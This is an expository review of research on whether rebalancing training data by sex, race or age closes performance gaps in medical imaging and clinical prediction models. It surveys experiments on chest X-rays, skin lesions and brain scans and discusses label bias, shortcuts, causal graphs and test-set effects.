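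The sex mix alone does not seem to explain how poor the heart failure results are. A model trained on 136 men, about as many as the original training set contained, missed 65% of deaths among men, compared with 28% for the original model. Leaving out about 73 women should not worsen predictions for men that much. The balanced model's 78% accuracy for women is also odd. About 32% of the women in the dataset died, so a model that missed 85% of those deaths could be at most about 72% accurate. The test data therefore probably differed before and after balancing. The study shows that the remedy can fail on a few hundred patients, but it is weak evidence about why.

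Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, found almost no effect of sex. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs, from other pneumonia, and from a mixture of both. They varied the share of women among 700 COVID-19 patients from 0% to 100% in eleven steps, and kept the 700 comparison images half male and half female. Mean accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9%.

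That result offers limited reassurance because the researchers reported accuracy for all test images together, so a loss for one sex could have cancelled a gain for the other. The COVID-19 images also came from one hospital group and the comparison images from a different dataset, so a network could have scored well partly by recognising the source. Age made more difference in the same study. When the researchers trained on a single age band, accuracy was lower for test patients whose ages were further from that band.

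Models that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans can perform better for women than for men even when the data are balanced by sex. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used data from 432 people, 126 of them with Alzheimer's disease, with women and men matched in number, age and diagnosis. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men, and their AUROC was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. The sexes did not differ significantly on two of three clinical measures of severity and differed at most weakly on the third, so the women were probably not just sicker and easier to diagnose.

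The researchers trained 50 models, but on only ten splits of largely the same people. Their significance test treated the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. They also could not test whether separate models for each sex would help, because halving the training set by itself caused a large drop in accuracy.

*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* studied models that estimate how far a person's brain measurements are from the norm. Errors were somewhat higher when one sex outnumbered the other by four to one in the training data than with a representative mix, and higher still at ten to one. They tended to be lower for the sex that was more common in training. Here the mix had the effect the simple account predicts, though the effect was small.

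### Detectors trained only on healthy people

Developers train anomaly detectors only on images without disease, and these models give a high anomaly score to any image unlike those they trained on. If the training data include few women, the model may give a healthy woman's X-ray a high score, causing a false alarm.

*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* trained 1,560 models on three chest X-ray datasets, varying the shares of men and women, of young and old patients and, in one dataset, of Black and White patients. The total size of the training set stayed the same. Performance was measured with a modified AUROC, which uses the sensitivity for all patients but the false-positive rate for only one group. This suits a clinic that applies one cut-off to everyone.

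A group's score rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. For sex, the correlation between share and score was 0.98. A straight line between the scores of models trained at 0% and 100% predicted the score for any other mix to within about 0.006 on average. The line was steeper for women than for men, and for young patients than for old ones. White patients' scores depended much less on the mix than other groups' scores did.

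Balanced training data did not produce equal scores for men and women. With balanced NIH data, the score was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Equal scores required 70% women on CheXpert, 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 100% on the NIH data. Since men's scores fall as their share shrinks, these mixes would achieve equality partly by making the model worse for men. For race, however, balanced data left no significant gap between groups.

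Whether the effect appeared depended on the metric. When the researchers calculated an ordinary AUROC within each group on the NIH data, adding patients from a group did not improve that group's AUROC. When a group is scarce in the training data, its healthy and sick members both get higher anomaly scores. This barely changes their ranking within the group, but it pushes more of the healthy ones over a shared cut-off. Checking only each group's AUROC would therefore have missed the harm.

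### A formula for a group's error

The experiments so far vary the mix and leave the total alone, so they cannot separate the value of a group's own patients from the value of everyone else's. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied both numbers and proposed a formula for the result. If m is the number of training patients from a group and n is the total number of training patients, then

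loss for the group ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ.

The loss is any measure of error, such as 1 minus the AUROC. The other five quantities are constants that researchers estimate separately for each group.

The term σ²/m^p is the part of the error that only data from the group's own patients can reduce. It is zero if group membership has no bearing on the prediction and the model reflects this. The term τ²/n^q is the part that data from patients in any group can reduce, and it is zero if a developer trains a separate model for each group. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data is added, for example because the images do not contain enough information.

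A model's accuracy for one group can depend on data from that group and from others. Suppose blood pressure rises with age at the same rate in two groups, but one group starts higher. Patients from both groups help to estimate the rate, but only a group's own patients help to estimate its baseline. Rolf and colleagues show that in a statistical model with one shared pattern and a separate baseline for each group, the error from the baseline shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of the group's own patients in the training data.

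For an invented example, suppose σ² and τ² are 1, p and q are 0.5, and δ is 0.05. A group with 100 patients in a training set of 10,000 then has a loss of 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.16. Raising the group to 1,000 patients within the same total cuts the loss to about 0.09. Doubling the total by adding patients from other groups instead only cuts the loss from 0.16 to about 0.157. Copying the group's 100 patients ten times effectively changes neither m nor n.

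The formula also gives the training mix that minimizes average loss over the whole population. If two groups have the same σ and p, each group's ideal share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data. With p = 0.2, it should supply 14%. So even a developer who cares only about the average should over-represent a minority, because extra patients from a small group bring a larger improvement than extra patients from a large one. A group's ideal share also increases with its σ.

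Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. The only medical one was a collection of skin lesion images, which they split into patients under 55 and patients 55 or over. For the older patients, the fitted τ was almost zero, so images of younger patients barely improved results for this group. The fitted p was 0.20. By the fitted curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 images of older patients would raise their AUROC from about 0.907 to 0.919, and halving the part of the error that depends on the number of these images would take 32 times as many. For the younger patients, images from both age groups helped. Average loss rose sharply when older patients supplied less than about 20% of the training images.

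They also tested the formula as a planning tool on book reviews. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the mix of genres for a larger sample. The chosen mix led to a lower loss for the genre on which the model did worse than either an even or a representative mix did, without raising the average loss.

The individual constants are much less reliable than the overall curve, because very different combinations can fit the same results almost equally well. In the book data, one genre's fitted curve had a high floor, while the other's had no floor but a p of only 0.02. A term with such a small p hardly falls between 2,500 and 50,000 reviews, so over that range it looks just like a floor. The difference matters to a developer because more data would eventually reduce the error from a slowly falling term but never the error from a floor.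 Rolf and colleagues caution against taking the estimates literally.

The fit can also fail. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, repeated the procedure on chest X-rays. For one sex, the estimate of τ was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of about 13,746. Their explanation was that changing the share of either sex made almost no difference in their data, so there was no curve to fit.

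### Why some groups need their own data

That absence of a curve needs an explanation, since sex did matter in the experiments of Larrazabal and colleagues. Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its latent representation (1,024 numbers in their chest X-ray network), and its last layer calculates the prediction from this list. If the representations of sick men and sick women overlap, and so do those of healthy men and healthy women, a rule learned from one sex will also work for the other. If the representations of the two sexes lie far apart, the model needs data from both.

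In medical data, some patient groups are much easier to tell apart than others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) describes models trained to identify a patient's subgroup in eleven combinations of dataset and characteristic. Their AUROC ranged from 0.642, not far above chance, to 0.986.

Alloula and colleagues tested the hypothesis on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the HAM10000 collection of skin lesions, a set of online comments and a set of coloured digits. They trained a model on a random part of the data and then fine-tuned it on eleven versions of the rest, with a group's share running from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Every version of a dataset had the same number of fine-tuning examples, 22,353 for the chest X-rays. They repeated this for up to ten characteristics per dataset, with nine runs for each mix, and then fitted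 a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share.

The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%. For fully fine-tuned models, the table gives some of the slopes, averaged over the two groups and converted to percentage points of balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | How the researchers divided the images | Gain from 0% to 100% share |
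|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Female or male | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | At random | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Male or female | 5.8 |
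| Skin lesions | Under or over 50 | 4.9 |
| Skin lesions | At random | −1.0 |

For chest X-rays, how the technician took the image mattered more than the patient's sex or age. Sex and age mattered much more for skin lesions than for X-rays, which agrees with the other skin experiments.

The near-zero slope for sex in chest X-rays contradicts Larrazabal and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their models had been pretrained only on everyday photographs, so everything they learned about X-rays came from the chosen mix. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already trained on 33,237 chest X-rays from both sexes, and those models had to recognise only one condition, fluid around the lungs. When Alloula and colleagues trained from scratch, slopes in the loss were about ten times as steep as when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

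The researchers found three common explanations for the differences between slopes to be unreliable across datasets, though not always wrong. A group may benefit most from extra data because it was scarce in the original training set, because the original model served it badly, or because of how common the disease is within the group (class imbalance). For skin lesions, none of these correlated with the slopes, but the test was weak because it had only ten groups. For chest X-rays, only the original model's accuracy did, with a moderate correlation of 0.52. For online comments, the correlation with the slope was 0.93 for original accuracy and −0.95 for class imbalance.

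The coloured digits gave a cleaner comparison because the researchers could make the groups equal in every other respect. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Red and green digits overlapped in the latent representation, and accuracy on each colour hardly depended on its share. Low and high digits lay about twice as far apart as red and green ones, and accuracy on each fell sharply as its share dropped. The groups had the same prevalence, initial accuracy and original share, so none of the usual explanations could account for the difference. Similarly, among Gao and Cui's simulated patients, a difference in group size did harm only if the groups also differed in distribution.

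### A limit on how much the mix can matter

Alloula and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis. Take two models that use the same latent representation and differ only in the last layer, which a developer has fine-tuned on two different mixes. Then, for any group,

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where both changes are absolute values and accuracy is balanced accuracy.

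The theorem requires the total variation distance between the two groups' latent representations to be at most ε, both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not. Among the sick, for example, this distance is the largest difference, over all regions of the latent space, between the fraction of women and the fraction of men whose representations fall in the region. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

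The proof starts from the last layer, which divides the space into a region where the model predicts disease and one where it does not. The sensitivity for women is the fraction of sick women in the disease region, so it lies within ε of the sensitivity for all sick patients. Fine-tuning on another mix moves the boundary, but the new sensitivity for women is again within ε of the new overall figure. The change for women can therefore exceed the overall change by at most 2ε, with ε from the gap before fine-tuning and ε from the gap after. The same argument works for specificity.

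If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, a group's accuracy can change by at most 0.05 × 2 + 0.01 = 0.11, or 11 points. If ε is 0.5, the limit reaches 100 points, so the theorem no longer restricts how much the group's accuracy can change. Accuracy for groups that overlap cannot depend much on the training mix, but accuracy for groups that lie far apart may or may not depend on it.

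In practice the limit is loose. For most groups outside the skin data it was between 0 and 0.25, while fine-tuning only the last layer changed accuracy by no more than about two points on average in any of the three real datasets. For skin lesions the limit was always above 0.5, since even random halves of the data appeared to be more than 0.25 apart. The researchers attribute this to the small test set of 1,000 images, because small samples inflate the measured distance.

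Another problem is that the estimates of ε may be too low. The theorem requires the distance between the complete distributions, but the researchers measured the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike on every single number and still differ in how the numbers vary together. The measured distances are therefore better used to rank characteristics than as a guarantee.

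### Does separation predict where balance helps?

The distance ranked characteristics fairly well. In each of the three real datasets, characteristics whose groups lay further apart in the original model tended to have steeper slopes, and two other measures of distance gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The low end is weak, and each correlation is based on only about five to ten characteristics.

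Separation in the original model evidently does not fully explain why a group needs its own data. In that model, skin lesions on the trunk and on the limbs were about as close together as random halves of the data, but accuracy in the fully fine-tuned models depended more on this division than on sex or age.

Accuracy changed about twice as steeply with a group's share of the training data near the extremes as over the full range, so the first and last tenths of that share make the most difference. This is consistent with the skin models that performed well on men when only 5% of the training set was men. Accuracy depended slightly more on the mix when the fine-tuning set was smaller.

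To find out whether separation causes the dependence, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty during the original training that pushed the groups' representations together. This reduced the measured separation by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. That loss of 5.7 percentage points is large compared with the one-point effect the penalty removed, and the model might have become less sensitive to the mix only because it had lost some of its ability to detect disease. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

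The most practical test used two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pre-trained on more than a million images. The researchers measured the separation between groups of MIMIC-CXR images before fine-tuning. Groups that differed in view or procedure were furthest apart, followed by those that differed in age, ethnicity and sex. If the hypothesis is right, a developer with a limited budget should balance the imaging conditions first.

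The results agreed. An even mix of views or procedures in the fine-tuning data raised a group's accuracy by two to three percentage points compared with leaving the group out entirely, while an even mix by sex or race made little difference. Across all characteristics, the correlation between separation and how much accuracy depended on the mix was between 0.60 and 0.95. It was 0.78 when the researchers adapted CheXagent by adjusting a small set of parameters added inside the network, instead of only the last layer.

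These gains are modest, and the tests covered only yes-or-no predictions. The groups were also coarse. "Non-White" combines people whose images may differ, so finding that the share of White versus non-White patients hardly matters does not show that the same is true for the share of Black or Asian patients, for example. The researchers do not offer a formula for the best mix because they think confounding and noise would make a precise target, such as 35% women, unreliable. They also warn that others could misuse the results to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

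The hypothesis concerns how much a group's accuracy changes with its share of the training data, so a group with a flat slope can still have poor results. Alloula and colleagues found groups that were among the worst served by the original model and gained almost nothing from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. Adjusting the mix does not address the cause of these groups' poor results.

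## Causes of performance gaps that a new mix of patients cannot remove

In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, models performed badly on some groups whatever the groups' share of the training data, so scarcity cannot have been the only cause. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, classify the possible causes by splitting a model's error on a group into bias, variance and noise.

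### Bias, variance and noise

A developer could train many models of the same kind, each on a new random sample of patients, and have them all vote on each new patient.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available measurements. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no rule can get both right.
- Bias is the error that the majority vote adds to this, for example because the model is too simple for the pattern in that group. This statistical term has nothing to do with prejudice.
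- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the majority vote, each having trained on different patients.

A group's error is the sum of these parts, so the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part. For yes-or-no predictions, the parts must be weighted before they are added, because a model that disagrees with a wrong majority vote is right.

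Recruiting more patients reduces variance. Reducing bias may require a more flexible model or other features, and reducing noise requires new measurements. Resampling does little to reduce any of the three. If a model is too rigid to fit both groups well, resampling improves the fit for the small group by shifting some bias onto the large one. Resampling adds no patients, so it cannot reduce variance as recruitment does, and it leaves noise unchanged.

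Suppose the lowest error rate the available measurements allow is 5% in group A and 15% in group B. No mix of training patients can bring B's error rate below 15%, so the only way to make the groups equal is to make more mistakes in A. Researchers call this levelling down because it harms A without helping B. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only with new information or by adding bias or variance.

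They also predicted deaths in hospital from the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours of intensive care, using records of 25,879 adults in Boston. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Patients whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "Other" had the highest. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's error rates for them were very different. Enlarging the training set narrowed some gaps, but each group's error seemed to level off. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the ethnic groups.

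The floor, like δ in Rolf and colleagues' formula, combines noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data. The two are hard to separate when a model uses thousands of variables, as this one did. Developers can still compare two models on the same patients. The noise is the same for both, so any difference must come from bias or variance.

The split also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately left biased labels out of their analysis, although these may be the hardest cause to fix.

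### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Label bias is systematic error in recorded diagnoses or outcomes that differs between groups. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a well-known example in *Science*. US health systems were choosing patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, and they had to be sicker than White patients to qualify for help.

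Balancing the training data would not have corrected this, because the added Black patients' costs would also understate their illness. The model would learn the same mistake from more examples. The remedy is to predict something other than cost, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

Underdiagnosis works in a similar way. Suppose doctors miss 25% of the sick patients in group B and none in group A. Among patients whose X-rays look the same and whose true risk is 60%, only 45% of those in group B have the diagnosis in their records (75% of 60%). The table shows the risk that a well-trained model would predict.

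| | B is 10% of the training data | B is 50% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Model cannot tell the groups apart | 58.5% for everyone | 52.5% for everyone |
| Model can tell the groups apart | 60% in A, 45% in B | 60% in A, 45% in B |

If group B's labels are wrong more often than the other group's, raising B's share of the training data does not help. When the image reveals the patient's group, the predictions do not change. When it does not, they get worse for both groups, because a larger part of the training data has wrong labels.

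Jones and Glocker (2025) report in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that the damage from mislabelling patients in one group depends on whether a model can recognise the group. In each of the eleven combinations of dataset and characteristic for which they had measured this, they relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels.

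Where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9, as in the skin and eye images, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, apparently because the other group's correct labels made up for the wrong ones. In chest X-rays, where the AUROC was above 0.9, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, and it fell further when the group was easier to identify. The other group was mostly unharmed. This suggests that the groups most in need of their own data are also the most exposed to errors in it, which makes gaps harder to fix by recruitment alone.

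Public datasets contain label errors. Software usually extracts the diagnoses in chest X-ray datasets from radiologists' reports, and it can misread phrases that rule a disease out. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example of a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. Two radiologists who checked a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert often disagreed with the labels. This does not show that the errors affect one group more than another, though Weng and colleagues suggest label errors as one explanation for the reversed gap in pneumothorax.

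### Poorer measurements and harder cases

A pulse oximeter is a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. According to a study that Xu and colleagues cite, low oxygen went undetected about three times as often in Black patients, because dark skin responds differently to the light. A model that uses these readings, for example to predict who will need a ventilator, has less accurate information about Black patients.

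Training on more patients might correct part of a pulse oximeter's error on dark skin. If the device reads too high by a constant amount, a model that knows the patient's skin tone could learn to subtract that amount. But if the readings also scatter more, each reading is consistent with a wider range of true oxygen levels, and more readings from the same kind of device do not narrow that range. This is noise as Chen and colleagues define it, and reducing it takes a better device or a blood test. If a developer uses the oximeter reading as the outcome to predict, the error becomes label bias.

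Sometimes the measurement is equally good in both groups but the disease is harder to see in one of them. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, give the example of breast tissue, which can cast a shadow over the lower lungs in a chest X-ray and make the image harder to read, even for a radiologist. Adding more women to the training data does not remove this shadow. Dense breast tissue similarly makes cancer harder to find in a mammogram, and density can differ between ethnic groups.

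The anatomical explanation is plausible, but researchers can easily adopt it too soon. Weng and colleagues found that the gap remained after cropping, and Ferrante and Echeveste accept that this result challenges the explanation. They leave open whether a gap that did come from anatomy would make a model unfair.

A model can perform worse on a group that supplies most of the data. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on each of several X-ray datasets and compared its AUROC between groups. They conclude that performance closely follows each group's share of the data, but their figures for PadChest do not fit this conclusion well. Women make up 53% of the patients in their PadChest sample, but the AUROC was 0.91 for women and 0.96 for men. Patients over 65 make up 63%, but the AUROC was 0.82 for them and 0.97 for patients aged 40 to 64, who make up 31%.

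A model can also seem to serve a group better than it does. Ferrante and Echeveste note that people with poor access to health care tend to seek help later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to detect. A model may therefore seem to do as well on them as on anyone else, although it would miss the disease at an earlier stage. Repeating these patients in the training data adds copies of late-stage cases but no examples of early disease.

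### Shortcuts tied to a hospital or scanner

A shortcut is a feature that occurs with a disease in the training data but has at most an indirect medical connection to it. Many of the patients in MIMIC-CXR are in intensive care, and their X-rays often show breathing tubes and chest drains. A model can learn to recognise this equipment instead of the disease, and will then miss the disease in patients who have not yet been treated. Balancing the numbers of men and women would not help, because drains would still be linked to disease in both.

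A model can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut to predicting disease. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public datasets an X-ray came from, and it had an average sensitivity of 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. It probably detected differences caused by scanners, image processing and text printed on the images. Disease rates also vary greatly between these datasets, with pneumothorax accounting for 10% of the labels in the researchers' CheXpert sample and only 0.2% in their PadChest sample. A model trained on both could cut its error by recognising PadChest images and hardly ever predicting pneumothorax for them.

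If a model relies on a shortcut tied to the hospital, and one group mostly attends one hospital, the shortcut can cause a performance gap between groups. A developer can make the groups equal in size without changing which hospital their patients come from, so the gap may remain.

### Why the cause matters more than the numbers

Two datasets can have the same imbalance for different reasons and need different treatment. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a patient's group can become linked to the label in a medical imaging dataset. Groups can differ in how common the disease is, how it looks on the scan, or how people or software label it. For each, the paper describes one difference that a model should learn and one that it should not.

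| What differs between groups | A model should learn this | A model should not learn this | Remedy for the harmful kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how often each racial group appears to have the disease | Resampling, or more data |
| Appearance | Breast density makes breast cancer look different in men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, so their disease looks more advanced | Better data |
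| Labelling | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels reports in one language less accurately than in another | New labels from one consistent policy |

In theory, resampling is a sound remedy for only one of these three harmful differences. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether anything other than collecting better data can generally correct an unwanted difference in appearance. In each row, the statistics can look the same whether or not the difference is legitimate, so the developer has to know where it came from. Public datasets often lack this information. A useful test is to ask whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased hospital, as the link between age and Alzheimer's disease would.

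Balancing can go wrong even when the link between group and disease really is unwanted. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, analyse joint balancing, which removes the link between the outcome and a patient's group or some other attribute, as the Kamiran–Calders weights do. The result depends on the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One small graph, with invented medical labels, is:

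smoking → lung disease ← neighbourhood → hospital → scanner marks

A patient's neighbourhood affects their risk of lung disease through air pollution and determines which of two equally large hospitals they attend. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own marks on the images. Half the patients at each hospital smoke. At hospital 1, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the disease. Hospital 2 serves a cleaner neighbourhood, and the rates there are 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers. Prevalence is therefore 40% at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2, so a model can use the scanner marks as a shortcut to predict disease, although the developer wants it to rely on smoking.

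Joint balancing sets disease prevalence to 30% at both hospitals by giving less weight to sick patients at hospital 1 and more weight to those at hospital 2. Since 75% of the sick patients smoke, the reweighting also changes the smoking rate from 50% at both hospitals to 46% at hospital 1 and 53% at hospital 2, so smoking becomes associated with the hospital.

Balancing the data does not completely remove the shortcut either. After balancing, 49% of smokers at hospital 1 have the disease, compared with 42% at hospital 2, so a model with information about smoking can still improve its predictions by using the scanner marks.

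The side effect also interferes with further corrections. Suppose the developer adds a training penalty that pushes the model to make the same predictions on average at both hospitals. With the original data, the penalty discourages the model from using scanner marks but doesn't affect its use of smoking. With the balanced data, predictions that use smoking also differ between the hospitals, so the penalty discourages the model from using a real cause of the disease.

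Schrouff and colleagues tested this graph on Amazon reviews, where the text of a review affects whether readers find it helpful. They altered common words such as "the" to mark an irrelevant attribute. On test data where the attribute was unrelated to helpfulness, accuracy for the worst-served group was 9% after balancing helpfulness alone and 40% after joint balancing. But a model trained with both balancing and the penalty was generally less accurate than one trained with the penalty on the original data.

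Diagnosis from a scan usually has a different causal graph, because the disease causes what the scan shows, and joint balancing suits this case better. The researchers trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with a band of coloured noise at the top of each image as the unwanted attribute. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. But worst-group accuracy was only 56% when they added a green cross whose position was also linked to the digit and balanced only the colour. It was zero when the colour depended on both the digit and the attribute.

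The last complication could plausibly occur in medicine. If either a disease or breast tissue can cast a shadow on the lower lungs, the shadow still helps predict the disease after the developer balances the training data by sex and disease. A model that relies on the shadow will still mistake healthy women for sick patients.

### Gaps that come from the test set

Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test patients, so any differences between patient groups also appear in the test set. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes a way to check for this. The researchers trained a network on CheXpert and chose a single cut-off for all patients that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%. Without changing the model, they then repeated some test patients and dropped others until the racial groups had the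 same size, age mix and disease prevalence.

| CheXpert test set | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": false-positive rate | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding": sensitivity | 79% | 84% | 80% | 81% |
| Fluid around the lungs: false-positive rate | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Fluid around the lungs: sensitivity | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |

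A false positive for "no finding" is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, so the original test seemed to show more underdiagnosis of Black patients. That gap disappeared after resampling. CheXpert's Black patients were younger on average, which probably contributed to the gap because younger patients were closer to the "no finding" cases in the network's internal representation. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR, which has a different racial mix, also had a 23% false-positive rate for Black patients in the original CheXpert test set. The composition of the test set therefore explains the gap better than the training mix does.

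For fluid around the lungs, most of the gap remained after resampling, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. Differences in age and prevalence do not explain this gap, and the researchers could not identify its cause.

A performance gap can still harm patients even if it disappears when the test set is resampled. The Black patients who come to that hospital are younger, and a clinic using this cut-off would still call more of the sick ones healthy. The check shows that training on more Black patients is probably the wrong remedy.

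The metric can also create a gap. Ferrante and Echeveste note that the usual measure of calibration error gets worse as the number of test patients falls, even if the model is equally well calibrated for everyone. A small group will therefore look badly calibrated just because it is small. Comparing test groups of equal size avoids this, but leaves less data for detecting real gaps.

Label bias has the opposite effect and hides a real gap. In the underdiagnosis example above, a model that can recognise group B predicts a 45% risk for patients in that group when their true risk is 60%. If the test records come from the same doctors, 45% of those patients have the diagnosis on file, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. A corrected model that predicted 60% would appear to overestimate the risk. Revealing the gap requires new labels, because resampling the test set leaves the wrong labels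 unchanged.

Some methods stop a model from using information about a patient's group. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same bias as the training data, such a method lowers the model's predictive power whenever it removes information the model was using. This may be why comparisons on ordinary test sets have found no consistent benefit from these methods.

### Adding data from other hospitals

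Resampling cannot supply new patients, so the obvious alternative is to add another hospital's data. This often helps, but it can also make a model worse for the patients it serves least well. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital dataset to a training set of chest X-rays from one hospital dataset lowered performance for the worst-served group in 43% of cases. This happened under favourable conditions, since the added data came from the same hospital as the test data. The paper attributes the drop to spurious correlations. If two hospitals have different disease rates, a model can learn to predict the disease from the hospital.

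In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe a trade-off in adding training data from another source. The extra patients improve a model by enlarging the training set, but can harm it because they differ from the patients it will serve. Depending on which effect is larger, an added source can raise or lower overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. The paper suggests measuring how different a source is before adding it.

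Adding data from the hospitals with the most patients from a group may not improve accuracy for that group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested this by starting from 1,000 intensive-care records and adding either another hospital's whole dataset or only its patients from one group. The number of available patients from a group did not predict how much that group's accuracy would change. At one hospital, every added dataset improved accuracy for White and Black patients and reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

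These studies concern adding hospitals to the training data, which is a separate problem from models losing performance when they move to a new hospital. Both problems make it risky to treat patients from the same group as interchangeable. Black patients at two hospitals, for example, differ in the equipment used, the doctors who treat them and the reasons they are in the data.

### Collecting better data

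Someone who attributes most gaps to skewed samples could argue that several of these causes also depend on who is missing from the data. Late disease dominates a group's records because those records leave out people who could not get an earlier appointment. In Jones and colleagues' language example, the labelling software does badly on Spanish reports because it was trained mostly on English ones. Using health cost as the outcome also penalises people who did not receive care.

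Better data can narrow performance gaps, but resampling cannot supply it. Jones and colleagues call the active collection of unbiased data one of the simplest and most effective remedies. Chen and colleagues found that gathering more data can often narrow gaps without the loss of accuracy that comes from constraining a model. When they used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. They estimated from fitted curves that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about four percentage points in missed high earners and eight in false alarms.

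What data to collect depends on the cause of the gap. If a group's error is still falling as its sample grows, recruiting more of its patients is worthwhile. If the error has levelled off, Chen and colleagues suggest finding the kinds of patient with the largest gap, such as the cancer patients in their intensive-care data, and measuring something new about them. If the labels are suspect, Rafferty and Rajan recommend that experts check a representative sample, since relabelling a whole dataset by hand is impractical.

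Recruiting more patients through the usual channels would reproduce many of the same problems. For example, a hospital that enrols another thousand patients from a region where doctors refer people late will get a thousand more scans of advanced disease.

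## Tests of resampling as a remedy against other methods and at other hospitals

Resampling cannot remove every cause of a performance gap, but it may work as well as the alternatives. Researchers have compared it with more elaborate methods, usually on patients from the dataset used to train the model and occasionally on patients from other hospitals.

### Simple balancing against more elaborate methods

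Much of the case for balancing comes from outside medicine. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses four standard datasets in which a label is linked to an irrelevant attribute. In one, a model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a model can do well on average by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. Each combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, is a group.

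The researchers compared balancing with two more complex methods. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps increasing the weight of whichever group currently has the largest error. Just Train Twice trains one model, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data with those examples repeated many times.

| Method | Uses the attribute in training | Worst-group accuracy, average of four datasets |
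|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% |
| Batches balanced by label | No | 76.2% |
| Undersampling by label | No | 69.6% |
| Batches balanced by group | Yes | 78.4% |
| Undersampling by group | Yes | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% |

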